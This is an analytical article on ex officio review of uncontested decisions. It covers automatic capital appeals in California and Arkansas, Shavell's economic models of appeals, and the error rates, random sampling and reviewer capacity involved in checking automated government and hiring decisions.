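# Ex officio review of high-stakes automated decisions that no one contests

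## What review without a complaint is

Ex officio review (Latin for "by virtue of office") is the re-examination of a decision without a complaint from the person affected, either because a rule requires it or on the reviewer's own initiative. Most systems for correcting official mistakes wait for someone to object. Two examples show the difference. In the first, a computer compares an unemployment claimant's file with her employer's returns, finds a mismatch and sends her a letter demanding repayment and a penalty. She does not understand the letter and misses the deadline for objecting. No official ever opens her file, and the penalty stands whether or not the computer was right. Her case is typical but hypothetical, and section 8 describes real penalties of this kind in Michigan.

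The other is Dennis Stanworth. He pleaded guilty to two murders in California, and a jury sentenced him to death. In 1967 he wrote to the California Supreme Court to waive his appeal, filed a formal abandonment of it, and swore that nobody had violated his constitutional rights. In *People v. Stanworth* (1969), the court refused to let him stop the case. The judges wrote that it was not entirely "his appeal" because the state also had an interest in it. They reviewed the record and found that the trial court had excused prospective jurors merely for disliking the death penalty, which broke a rule that the US Supreme Court had announced only after his trial. They left his convictions in place but set aside the death sentence.

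The claimant could have had a review but got none, while Stanworth got one he had done his best to prevent. His sentence was a human decision and her penalty was automated. The longest records of ex officio review concern human decisions like his, so how far they apply to automated decisions like hers is still an open question.

### Appeals, discretionary review and audits

An appeal begins when the person affected asks for it. California nevertheless speaks of an "automatic appeal" in capital cases, which the defendant takes "without any action by him" under the California Penal Code's *Section 1239* (2024). Older cases show that the defendant's role is largely a fiction. In the California Supreme Court's *People v. McGuire* (1937), the judges heard the case although the condemned man had filed no notice of appeal and nobody had written a brief for him. A year earlier, in the California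 Supreme Court's *People v. Stone* (1936), both defence lawyers told the court that they saw no ground for reversal. The judges still read the testimony, including the confession, and affirmed in an opinion of a few paragraphs.

Some procedures fall between review on request and ex officio review. A Scottish benefit claimant can ask for a "re-determination", which is a fresh decision on the claim. According to the Scottish Government's *Social Security Experience Panels*, the claimant could not withdraw that request under the rules at the time, so the agency had to decide again even if she had changed her mind. This is still not ex officio review, because the process starts only when she asks for it.

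Discretionary review lets a higher court choose its cases from those that the parties submit. The US Supreme Court chooses most of its cases this way. Somebody must petition first, and the grounds for choosing may have little to do with whether the lower court's decision was right. North Carolina's supreme court, for instance, looks for public interest, important legal principles or a conflict with precedent, and an ordinary mistake in one person's case may involve none of these.

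An audit of a system also differs from ex officio review, because the auditor studies how the system performs across many people and changes nobody's decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) says that a bias audit of hiring software "offers no individual re-review". An inquiry that starts without a complaint is not necessarily ex officio review either. The Ombudsman Western Australia can investigate public administration on its "own motion", but it usually does so for problems that affect many people, and its investigations end with findings and recommendations to agencies.

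Audits and reviews of single decisions each miss problems that the other finds. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, point out that reviewing single decisions may never expose a bias in the algorithm, which an audit is better placed to measure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population can be quite different from the information one person needs about her own case. A system that is right 95 times in 100 may pass its audit while five people are left with wrong decisions. A random audit, in which reviewers examine individual decisions drawn by chance, can both measure the system and serve as ex officio review, provided the reviewers correct the errors they find rather than only count them.

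### The choices in any design

The trigger is the fact that sends a decision to review. It can be the decision's category (such as a death sentence), its stakes, a risk score or a random draw. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions uses stakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that a human must make the final decision when a system falls into either of the directive's two highest impact levels. The official is then judging a machine's proposal, which is not strictly review because no decision has been made yet. But the official still has to judge an output that nobody has contested, and this kind of duty succeeds or fails for the same reasons as review.

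Under the Canadian rule, a human is involved before the decision takes effect. Similarly, California sets an execution date only after the state supreme court has affirmed the judgment. Ordinary benefit decisions take effect before any review. In *Challenging a decision*, North Lanarkshire Council tells residents that people who challenge the refusal of a benefit will generally receive nothing until the outcome. Early review spares people that wait but delays every correct decision in the same queue.

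Reviewers differ in how independent they are of the original decision-maker. *Challenging a decision from Social Security Scotland*, by One Parent Families Scotland, explains that a team with no part in the original decision carries out the re-determination. That team is independent of the colleagues who made the decision but not of the agency that employs them all, whereas a court is more independent. For automated decisions, Lyons and colleagues raise the possibility that an algorithm might do the review, and ask whether it would produce the same answer again.

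When a machine made the first decision, it matters a good deal whether the reviewer sees it, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. This tendency is called automation bias. Canada's immigration department tries to keep officers' decisions separate from its automated triage of visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) reports from the department's own impact assessment that officers do not learn the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. It is less clear whether this works, because the official peer review of the system looked mainly at the model and not at how officers decide. Concealment also makes it harder for a reviewer who disagrees with the machine's result to find the fault behind it, because the reviewer cannot see how the machine reached that result.

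The reviewer may decide the case again or only check it for error. Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues use as their model, has both kinds of review. In merits review, the reviewer asks whether the decision was the right one on the facts, law and policy, and can replace it. In judicial review, a court asks only whether the process was lawful, and sends the case back if it was not.

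The value of a fresh decision depends on the evidence available to the reviewer. The UK's Social Security Advisory Committee, in *Decision making and mandatory reconsideration*, found that when tribunals overturned officials' benefit decisions, the most common reason was persuasive oral or documentary evidence. Only one tribunal in four reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. A reviewer acting without a complaint has, by default, only the old file. Unless the rules require her to contact the person affected, she will miss many of the errors that an appeal would reveal.

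Review may also make the outcome worse. Citizens Advice Scotland's *ADP Data Report* (2026) describes Lynn, who receives a Scottish disability benefit. An official review and then a re-determination both cut her award, and she lost the mobility part. The decisions cited a lack of ongoing treatment, although she had been having intensive therapy through her doctor during mental health crises. A claimant who asks for a review accepts the risk of a worse outcome, but someone selected at random has not, which is a strong reason for a rule that ex officio review may only help the person. The drawback of such a rule is that mistakes in people's favour go uncorrected.

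The last question is what happens to similar cases once a reviewer has found an error. When humans made the decisions, similar cases can often be left alone, because the next official may not have made the same mistake. Stewart (2026) stresses in *Beyond Explanation* that automated systems make identical decisions across thousands of cases. A faulty rule found in one file has very likely affected others, and a reviewer without the power to reopen them can correct only the file under review.

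### Why decisions go uncontested

The reasons people don't contest decisions often have little to do with whether the decisions are right. Some people never learn that a decision was made. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that governments often give the subjects of automated decisions no notice. People can also be entirely unaware of decisions made by private businesses. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of an advertising network that shows an offer only to certain people, so the rest don't know they missed it.

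Others get a notice but can do nothing with it. Stewart imagines a woman whom a lender's algorithm turns down for "insufficient credit history". She knows the reason but cannot check the data behind it or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Even with evidence, she may find no forum that will hear her, or only one without standards, or she may win and still find that nobody corrects the record. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that decision makers have little incentive to give people evidence they could use in a challenge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that agencies might shape their explanations to discourage appeals, whether a human or an AI writes them. Some organisations go further and dispute that anyone may challenge them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) cites the city of São Paulo,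 which argued that facial recognition on its metro fell outside Brazil's data protection law.

Deadlines are short. CPAG, a British charity that advises on benefits, says people have 31 days to request most Scottish re-determinations, with an extension of up to a year for a good reason. In Social Security Scotland's *Client experiences of re-determinations, appeals and complaints* (2024), 72 per cent of respondents agreed that they had had enough time, but the survey covered only people who had managed to ask, so it missed those who did not ask because a month was too short.

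Lack of money and stamina also stops people from contesting decisions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, list cost, time and ignorance of one's rights among the things that keep people out of court even when an agency has plainly denied them due process. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British legal charity JUSTICE on benefit decisions made by people, found that officials had told claimants that a request for reconsideration was unlikely to succeed, or that they could not appeal at all. JUSTICE also heard that after two refusals many people see no point in a third attempt and put their energy into claiming something else. Claimants with mental health conditions or learning disabilities find it hardest to continue. Fear also deters people, since anyone who has heard of a case like Lynn's has reason not to challenge a poor award. A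 legal right to contest automated decisions (section 9) does little to remove most of these obstacles.

Finally, many wrong decisions favour the person they concern, who then has no reason to complain. A homeowner does not appeal when an algorithm values the house too low for tax, and neither does a traveller whose visa application an automated system has wrongly found eligible. Complaints therefore correct only the errors that harm the person concerned. Agencies look for some of the other errors themselves, since overpayments cost them money. But the Social Security Advisory Committee noticed that the official British measures of fraud and error left out people whom officials had wrongly refused a benefit, so those who did not appeal appeared in neither the appeal statistics nor the error statistics.

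### Four rates

Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 automated penalty letters and 100 of them are wrong. The error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong whether or not anyone reviews them, is 10 per cent. Fifty recipients object, so the contest rate is 5 per cent, and the other 950 letters form the uncontested pool. People who were wrongly penalised object more readily than others, so 30 of the 50 contested letters are wrong. A reviewer recognises 24 of those 30, a detection rate of 80 per cent. She also cancels one correct penalty, which is a false reversal. She has changed 25 of the 50 decisions in total, so her reversal rate is 50 per cent.

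Now let the same reviewer, no better and no worse at the work, go through the uncontested pool.

| | 50 contested letters | 950 uncontested letters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong letters that she recognises | 24 | 56 |
| Correct letters that she cancels | 1 | 44 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 10.5% |

Reviewing only complaints leaves 76 of the 100 errors uncorrected, 70 of them in files that nobody opened. When the reviewer also goes through the pool, she corrects 56 more, but almost half of her reversals in the pool are mistakes, because it contains so many correct letters that even a low error rate produces many wrong reversals. That may be tolerable with penalties, but it would be much less so if she were cancelling awards. The 950 files may also be far beyond reviewer capacity, which is the number of decisions that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given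 period. Section 2 covers reviewer capacity with formulas.

Real figures can be misread in the same ways. JUSTICE reports that only 46 per cent of one group of British claimants who could have appealed against human benefit decisions did so, about 360,000 people, and that 67 per cent of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. It concludes that more people with wrong decisions never appeal. That is very probably true, but we cannot assume the same 67 per cent rate for people who did not appeal, because those with the strongest cases may have been the ones who went on to a hearing. Disagreement does not measure error either. In Social Security Scotland's *Client Satisfaction Survey* for 2024–25, a quarter of the respondents who had received a decision from the agency, where staff decide claims, disagreed with it, but some of those decisions will have been correct.

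*Fairness Drift* (2026) reports that about 13 per cent of owners appeal to the assessor against an algorithmic valuation of their property, and half of those get a lower one. Owners of more expensive homes appeal more often and win more often. Owners in neighbourhoods with larger minority populations appeal less, although those who do appeal get somewhat larger reductions. The valuations that reach a reviewer are therefore a sample skewed by wealth and race. Lawsuits are more selective still. Challengers won 102 of the 120 resolved cases about algorithmic decisions that Stewart collected, but Stewart cautions that selection shapes such results, and this 85 per cent win rate does not measure how often algorithmic decisions are wrong. To estimate the error rate, reviewers have to draw decisions at random from all those made, contested or not, and someone has to know how many errors the reviewers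 miss.

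## What models say about reviewer capacity and error rates

### The case for waiting for complaints

The strongest argument for leaving review to complaints comes from Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), he argued that people have information about whether a tribunal has wronged them, and that a right of appeal is a cheap way to use it. The higher tribunal hears only the cases people bring to it, whereas more careful trials would cost extra in every case. In his view, this also explains why the disappointed party starts an appeal, rather than the higher tribunal reopening cases itself. He was writing about courts rather than automated systems, but his argument challenges ex officio review of any kind.

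The cost of appealing sorts wrong decisions from correct ones because an appeal is worth more to someone with a wrong decision, which the reviewer is more likely to reverse. In his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996), Shavell gives the exact condition. Let *R*₁ be the expected return from appealing a wrong decision, *R*₀ the expected return from appealing a correct one, and *c* the cost of the appeal. If *R*₁ > *c* > *R*₀, people appeal if and only if the decision was wrong.

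Of the 1,000 penalty letters in section 1, 100 are wrong. Suppose that each penalty is $1,000, that all recipients know whether theirs is correct, and that the reviewer cancels 80 per cent of the wrong penalties she reviews and 5 per cent of the correct ones. An appeal is then worth $800 to a person with a wrong letter and $50 to anyone else. If appealing costs $200 in time and trouble, only the 100 people with wrong letters appeal. The reviewer opens 100 files and corrects 80 errors. If she had reviewed all 1,000, she would have corrected the same 80 errors with ten times the work, and cancelled 45 correct penalties as well.

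The cost of appealing has to fall between what people with correct decisions can expect to gain from an appeal and the larger amount that people with wrong decisions can expect. Shavell points out that the state can adjust this cost. If appealing cost only $20, everyone would appeal, but a $100 fee would deter people with correct decisions. If it cost $1,000, no one would appeal, but a $500 subsidy would make it worthwhile for people with wrong decisions.

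### When people cannot tell, or cannot pay

Now suppose the recipients cannot tell whether their letters are right, perhaps because a computer calculated the amount from records they have never seen. Each knows only that one letter in ten is wrong, so an appeal is worth $125 on average to each of them (a tenth of $800 plus nine-tenths of $50). If an appeal costs $200, nobody appeals, and all 100 errors stand. If the agency brings the cost below $125, everyone appeals, and the agency is back to reviewing every file. No fee or subsidy can lead only the people with wrong letters to appeal, because they don't know their letters are wrong. Changing the cost also has no effect on someone who never learns of the decision.

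Sorting also fails when the cost of appealing differs between people. Filling in a form may take $50 worth of one recipient's time, while another, who is ill or afraid of losing more, would need $1,000 of help to complete it. A fee high enough to deter the first from appealing a correct penalty would make it even harder for the second to contest a wrong one. Subsidizing the second would work in theory, but the agency would have to know who she is. No realistic subsidy would persuade people to appeal errors in their favour, since appealing would leave them worse off.

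Unequal access to appeal may affect the first decision too. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) models a trial judge who is unbiased but dislikes having her decisions reversed. If she dislikes this enough, her judgments favour the side with more resources, because that side is better able to appeal. An agency that adjusted its software to reduce successful appeals would have a similar incentive, although Hübert's model concerns human judges.

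Edward Schwartz challenged a different assumption in *A Comment on the Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge can infer that every appellant deserves to win. But if judges reversed every decision on that ground, people with correct decisions would appeal too, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Shavell replied that appeal judges decide on what happened at trial. Teachers of civil procedure had told him that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason, and perhaps a ground for reversal. When no one has complained, reviewers who believe that wronged people complain may treat the silence as evidence that the decision was right and read the file less closely.

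A right of appeal can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argues that the threat of an appeal keeps first-instance judges from straying too far from good decisions, and that it costs little when judges can anticipate appeals and decide so as to avoid them. Where almost nobody appeals, the threat is weak. In *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (2014), Chopard, Marion and Roussey keep Shavell's assumption that people appeal only after errors, but find that appeals can still make decisions less accurate overall. A judge who worries about her reputation tries harder when others can reverse her, but one who cares mainly about the final outcome may relax because the appeal court will catch her mistakes. Ex officio review could also make officials less careful, and the risk is probably greater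 if they know that every file will be reviewed.

### A cheap look before a full review

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010) compares a direct appeal with discretionary review, in which the court takes a brief look before deciding whether to hear the case in full. In the paper's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. From the preliminary look, the court learns whether the chance of reversal is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. A full appeal is worth its cost only when the chance is 90 per cent, which gives an expected net gain of $125,000.

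The court's best choice then depends on the chance of reversal before anyone looks at the case. At 30 per cent, a preliminary look has a one in four chance of finding a strong case. That is worth $31,250, more than the $20,000 the look costs. At 15 per cent, the chance of finding a strong case falls to one in sixteen, and the look is not worth its cost. At 80 per cent, it is not worth its cost either, because the court will nearly always go on to a full appeal. By Shavell's thresholds, the court should end the case below 23 per cent, take a preliminary look between 23 and 69 per cent, and go straight to a full appeal above 69 per cent. If full appeals are the only option, the court should hold one when the chance of reversal is 40 per cent or higher.

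Appellants apply a lower standard because they pay only part of the cost of an appeal. An appellant whose own share is $40,000 gains on average from appealing if her chance of success is at least 16 per cent. Shavell reports that about three-quarters of the hundreds of thousands of appeals in the United States each year fail. Even among people who have had a trial, then, appeals separate wrong decisions from correct ones much less accurately than in the 1995 model.

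Shavell leaves the choice of procedure to the appellant because the court knows nothing about a case until it has at least glanced at it. When no one contests a decision, the agency has to estimate the chance of error from the type of decision, a risk score or an earlier audit. A pool in which 5 per cent of decisions are wrong falls far below the 23 per cent threshold, but that threshold assumes that an appeal costs $100,000. Suppose instead that a desk review costs $60 and that correcting a wrong decision is worth $6,000. Ignoring false reversals, review would then cover its cost once 1 per cent of decisions were wrong if the reviewer recognised every error, or about 1.7 per cent if she recognised 60 per cent of them. Higher stakes also lower the threshold. Shavell notes that a direct appeal with a 15 per cent chance of reversal becomes worthwhile if a reversal is worth $1 million. His models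 thus give some support to triggers based on stakes, even though they assume that someone has complained.

In his basic model, a decision that the court upholds also has no value, because the outcome stays the same. But a random audit has to count upheld decisions to estimate what share of the pool is wrong.

### What complaints reveal about the error rate

Let *a* be the contest rate and *r* the reversal rate among contested decisions, and suppose for the moment that reviewers are always right. The errors they find then make up a share *ar* of all decisions. The uncontested pool is the remaining 1 − *a*. Since nobody has looked at it, it may contain no errors at all or nothing but errors. The error rate *e* therefore lies somewhere in this range:

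*ar* ≤ *e* ≤ *ar* + (1 − *a*)

The width of the range is 1 − *a*, whatever the reversal rate. For the penalty letters in section 1, where recipients contested 5 per cent and won half the time, the error rate could be anything from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent. The example set it at 10 per cent, but no one could work that out from the appeals alone. For the property valuations in the same section, where about 13 per cent of owners appealed and half of them won, the bounds are 6.5 and 93.5 per cent. Section 6 applies the same bounds to insurers.

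The range narrows if we assume that people with wrong decisions are at least as likely to complain as people with correct ones. Errors are then no more common in the pool than among the contested decisions, so the upper bound falls to *r*. For the penalty letters, the range is still 2.5 to 50 per cent. The assumption also fails where errors favour the people concerned.

More complaints also narrow the range of possible error rates, but only by one percentage point for each additional percentage point of people who contest their decisions. Narrowing the range to 10 points would require 90 per cent of people to contest. Reviewing files that officials pick out as suspicious has the same weakness. If they examine 1,000 of 95,000 uncontested decisions this way, they learn whether those 1,000 were correct but nothing about the other 94,000, because the files they picked were unlike the ones they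 left. With a random sample of 1,000, they can estimate the error rate among the rest. Every decision is equally likely to be selected, so the share of errors in the sample differs from the share in the pool only by chance, and the difference is likely to be smaller in a larger sample.

The following table shows the 95 per cent intervals for different samples when reviewers make no mistakes and find that 5 per cent of the sampled decisions are wrong.

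| Decisions drawn at random | Errors found | Plausible error rate for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Halving the uncertainty in an estimated error rate takes about four times as many files. The size of the pool hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 1,000 files give about as precise an estimate for ten million decisions as for 100,000. An audit of a large automated system therefore needs to review only a small share of its decisions. But if 2 per cent of the decisions concern people with a certain disability, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, too few for a useful estimate of that group's error rate. The agency can draw extra files from that group and give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate. If a sample of 300 files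 contains no errors, the error rate could still be about 1 per cent.

### What ten reviewers can do

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 5 per cent of them, or 5,000, are wrong. A proper review takes 45 minutes, and each reviewer has 1,400 hours a year for reviews. Reviewing every decision would take 75,000 hours, which would require about 54 reviewers. The agency has ten, who can review 18,667 decisions a year. They catch 60 per cent of the wrong decisions they review and wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct ones.

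If the ten reviewers are given a random sample of decisions, about 933 of their cases are wrong. They catch 560 of these errors but also reverse 355 correct decisions. If a trigger instead sent them only a category of decisions in which 15 per cent are wrong, they would catch 1,680 errors in the same hours.

| | Ten reviewers, random draw | Ten reviewers, category with 15% wrong | 54 reviewers, every decision |
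|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 18,667 | 18,667 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 933 | 2,800 | 5,000 |
| Errors caught | 560 | 1,680 | 3,000 |
| False reversals | 355 | 317 | 1,900 |
| Reversal rate | 4.9% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| Share of reversals that are wrong | 39% | 16% | 39% |
| Wrong decisions left at the end | 4,795 | 3,637 | 3,900 |

The last row includes the errors that false reversals create as well as those that reviewers miss or never see. By that count, the agency has more wrong decisions when 54 people review everything than when ten people review the right category. Outside that category, only 2.7 per cent of decisions are wrong, and reviewers would correct about 1,320 errors while making 1,583 new ones. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false reversal rate.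 Here that threshold is 3.2 per cent.

This threshold gives a false reversal the same weight as an uncorrected error, though a false reversal is often less serious. If the rules allow review only to help the person, an agency might reasonably accept 1,583 undeserved awards in order to make 1,320 deserved ones.

The reversal rate of 4.9 per cent looks like an excellent estimate of the true error rate of 5 per cent, but the match is an accident. The reviewers miss two errors in every 100 cases and make almost as many false reversals, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If only 1 per cent of decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would still reverse 2.6 per cent of them. In the category where 15 per cent are wrong, they reverse 10.7 per cent. A larger sample does not help, because it measures the reviewers' mistakes more precisely along with everything else. If *d* and *f* are known,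 the error rate follows from the reversal rate *r* in a random draw:

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The correction widens the margin of error. A sample of 1,000 cases gives the reversal rate to within about 1.3 points, but the corrected error rate only to within about 2.3, even if *d* and *f* are known exactly. Measuring *d* and *f* requires giving reviewers cases whose right answers are already known, as the experiments in section 7 do.

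### Backlog

When a rule sends reviewers more cases than they can examine, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose the trigger selects 20,000 cases a year for the ten reviewers, who finish 18,667. The queue grows by 1,333 a year, and after three years it holds 4,000 cases, about eleven weeks of work. If the rule required review of all 100,000 decisions without adding staff, a case that arrived at the end of the first year would wait more than four years.

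Queues form even when capacity is sufficient on average, because cases arrive in bunches and some take far longer than others. In the textbook model of a single reviewer, with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review time, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 45 minutes, the average wait is nearly 7 hours when the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time and about 74 hours at 99 per cent. An office that employs just enough reviewers for the average load can therefore expect delays. The risk is greater when software makes the decisions, because an agency can double a program's output much faster than it can recruit and train reviewers.

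When a queue builds up, time per case is the easiest thing to cut. If the ten reviewers halve their time to 22.5 minutes per file, they can review 37,333 files. But if their detection rate also halves, to 30 per cent, they would catch the same 560 errors in a random draw as before and make twice as many false reversals, assuming these stay at 2 per cent of correct decisions. The agency could still truthfully report that it had doubled the number of reviews. A more honest response is to review fewer cases properly and drop the surplus at random. If reviewers choose which cases to skip, they will probably skip the thick files, and the remaining cases will no longer represent the pool.

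### Reviewing the most suspicious cases first

The category with 15 per cent errors was assumed, and a real agency would have to find it. One way is to have a second program rank decisions by how suspicious they look. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, simulated this. He had no access to an employer's software, so he trained a scoring program on public US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage of hiring. His method replaces the sex, race and age group in each record with those of the favoured group, scores the record again, and ranks the records by how much their scores changed. A candidate counts as harmed if the program rejected her but would have advanced her after the change.

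Of the 14,653 records in the test, 0.9 per cent, or roughly 130, belonged to candidates harmed in this sense. Reviewing the 5 per cent of records whose scores had moved most found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5 per cent found 6 per cent. Selecting the same share of records only by membership of a disadvantaged group did no better than chance. The 1 per cent of records whose scores had moved most contained half of the harmed candidates, but reviewers would have to check 34 per cent of records to find 80 per cent of them, and 54 per cent to find 90 per cent.

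These figures show how well a ranking can concentrate one kind of error, but they do not measure what a review team would achieve. No human reviewed anything, so the 55 per cent figure holds only if reviewers recognise every harmed candidate they see. The test is also partly circular, because the same calculation ranks the records and defines who was harmed. Anyone able to rerun the scores could list all the harmed candidates without a ranking. Barach acknowledges that the method finds only the influence of the characteristics he specified. When he corrected every decision that these characteristics had changed, women still advanced at only 45 per cent of the rate for men, up from 8 per cent, because education and working hours accounted for much of the remaining difference.

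Reviewers can also save time by examining rules instead of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30 per cent of which surgeons never transplant. The normal procedure offers a kidney to patients in waiting-list order, and a kidney that many of them refuse may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Models trained on past offers predict whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. When that looks unlikely, the program recommends offering the kidney out of order, which passes over patients higher on the list.

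The program acts only on rules with enough evidence behind them. For each rule, the researchers calculated a 99 per cent interval for the share of kidneys that were accepted within 100 offers, and compared it with a threshold of two-thirds. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, the program may act on the rule. Otherwise it leaves the kidney to another decision-maker, unless a second model's rules decide the case. As in an audit, a larger sample narrows the interval. If 75 of 100 past kidneys covered by a rule were accepted within 100 offers, the interval would run from about 63 to 84 per cent, which includes the threshold, so the program would not act on the rule. If 225 of 300 were accepted, also 75 per cent, the interval would run from about 68 to 81 per cent and the program would act.

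The program decided on 93.5 per cent of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred on the other 6.5 per cent (1,393). Pollack and colleagues propose checking its rules against medical research before it is used, so that it does not automate a bad habit of past surgeons. They had an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 compare 113 rules with 20 publications and sort them into rules to keep, rules to consider reversing and rules that need more review. Checking rules could save a great deal of reviewer time. A human expert who spent a full day on each of the 113 would need a little over half a working year, and could stop a faulty rule before it affected anyone.

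The study is a simulation on past data and did not test human experts. A more complex model stood in for the expert on the deferred kidneys, and the researchers describe the AI agent's check as exploratory. Even a sound rule gets some cases wrong. The two models behind the rules predicted correctly for about 79 and 80 per cent of the test kidneys. A reviewer who approves a rule accepts all the errors it will make on kidneys that are exceptions to it, without ever seeing those cases.

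### What only a random draw finds

Both forms of targeting depend on someone having anticipated the fault. Barach's ranking would put a candidate whose diploma the software had misread near the bottom of the list, because changing her sex or race would barely change her score. The kidney program defers cases in which its confidence is low, so a high-confidence mistake passes unless the rule check catches it. Ranking cases by one kind of suspected fault doesn't help reviewers find other kinds, which weakens Barach's case for replacing sampling with triage.

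Suppose the invented agency reviews only the category with 15 per cent errors, and a software update then raises the error rate everywhere else from 2.7 to 8 per cent. The number of wrong decisions outside the category rises from 2,200 to about 6,500. The error rate inside the category stays the same, so reviewers still reverse 10.7 per cent of their cases and the agency's statistics look the same as before. The agency will even seem to have chosen the right category, since no one has found errors anywhere else. A random sample of 1,000 cases from outside the category would have produced about 36 reversals before the update and 66 after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

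Such a draw would take 750 of the agency's 14,000 reviewing hours. In an ordinary year, the reviewers would miss about 90 errors they would otherwise have caught in the category and find about 16 elsewhere, so the agency would catch about 74 fewer errors out of 1,680.

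## Court records: automatic appeals in the United States

The models in section 2 need figures that few institutions collect: how often reviewers reverse decisions that a rule requires them to review, how many wrong decisions they uphold, and how long they take. The fullest American records come from death penalty cases, where many states start an appeal even if the prisoner doesn't request one. Judges and juries, not automated systems, made all the decisions in this section.

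### The hanging of Rush Griffin

On 21 January 1935, a Los Angeles judge sentenced Rush Griffin, aged 19, to death for robbing and murdering a medical student. A public defender filed an appeal the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight led to automatic appeals in death row cases* (2007), a deputy clerk then failed to tell the state supreme court about the appeal or send it the trial transcript. An appeal normally stopped an execution because the supreme court routinely told the prison to wait, but this time the court did not know about the appeal.

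Another letter could have saved Griffin. It came from the trial court's clerk, who mentioned the appeal when he sent the death warrant to San Quentin prison. But the warden was on leave after being beaten in a prison break, and the letter went into the files, apparently before the acting warden had seen it. When the warden returned, he telephoned the supreme court to ask about Griffin and was told there was no appeal. He later wrote that Griffin knew no more about the appeal than he did. The prison hanged Griffin in early April, and a messenger brought the appeal papers to the supreme court a few days later. Time magazine described the deputy clerk as "furiously embarrassed".

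A state senate committee held hearings and recommended making appeals automatic for every death sentence and setting no execution date until the trial judge had received notice that the higher court had affirmed the sentence. The legislature passed the bill 79 to 0, and the governor signed it that July.

Griffin's lawyer contested the sentence at once, but the objection got lost before it reached the people who could act on it. The legislature made the appeal independent of anyone's paperwork rather than just improving the paperwork, so the rule now also covers prisoners who never object. It also changed what happens when a letter is lost, which probably matters as much. Before 1935, a lost letter allowed an execution to go ahead, whereas afterwards it would leave the prisoner alive until someone found it.

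### From judgment to decision

Under the California Penal Code, the trial lawyer must stay on the case after a death sentence until certain further duties are complete. The court reporter, the clerk, the trial lawyers and the judge then review the transcript and certify it. *Justice Delayed?* (Latzer and Cauthen, 2007), a federally funded study of capital appeals, cites research from the 1990s that found this step alone could take years in California. The state supreme court appoints a lawyer for a prisoner who has none. Both sides file briefs, and the judges write an opinion.

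The judges must do more than answer the lawyers' arguments. In *People v. Stanworth*, the California Supreme Court relied on two of its older decisions. One required it to examine the complete trial record to find out whether the defendant had a fair trial, and the other required it to explain its conclusion in a formal opinion. In *Montiel v. Chappell* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted that this duty remains even when no defence lawyer appears and nobody files a brief.

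*People v. McGuire*, the 1937 case without a defence brief, shows what such a review can look like. The attorney general did not file a brief either, only a statement of the facts. The California Supreme Court checked the statement against the record and found it correct. McGuire had testified that his gun went off by accident while he and a shopkeeper struggled over it face to face. The judges pointed out that one of the two bullets had entered the shopkeeper's back. They found no error that had harmed McGuire's case and affirmed the judgment less than eight months after the shooting.

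That was a real check of the evidence, but the judges had the prosecution's summary before them and nobody to argue the other side. The court took more care with Dennis Stanworth, who tried to stop his own appeal (see section 1). He told his lawyer either to support dropping the case or to step aside, but the judges refused to let him dismiss the lawyer. They reasoned that a prisoner who will not act to save his own life is in the same position as one who cannot.

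### When the prisoner wants no appeal

In December 1987, Ronald Gene Simmons shot two people dead in Russellville, Arkansas, and wounded three others. Police then found the bodies of 14 members of his family at his home. He was sentenced to death at two trials and did not want to appeal either sentence. Arkansas had no automatic appeal. When a prisoner declined to appeal a death sentence, the state supreme court reviewed only whether he understood the choice between life and death and had knowingly given up his rights. Simmons told the trial court that he was "not seeking any technicalities", and he had rejected all seven possible grounds for reversal that his lawyer took him through.

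Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row in Arkansas, asked the US Supreme Court to require an appeal anyway. He argued that the state's judges compared each death sentence with others, so leaving Simmons out would distort the comparison if a court reviewed a new death sentence against Whitmore. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), Chief Justice Rehnquist answered that this injury was too speculative. Whitmore would first have to win a new trial, then receive another death sentence, and then benefit from being compared with Simmons, a mass murderer. Whitmore also could not act on Simmons's behalf, because Simmons was competent to speak for himself.

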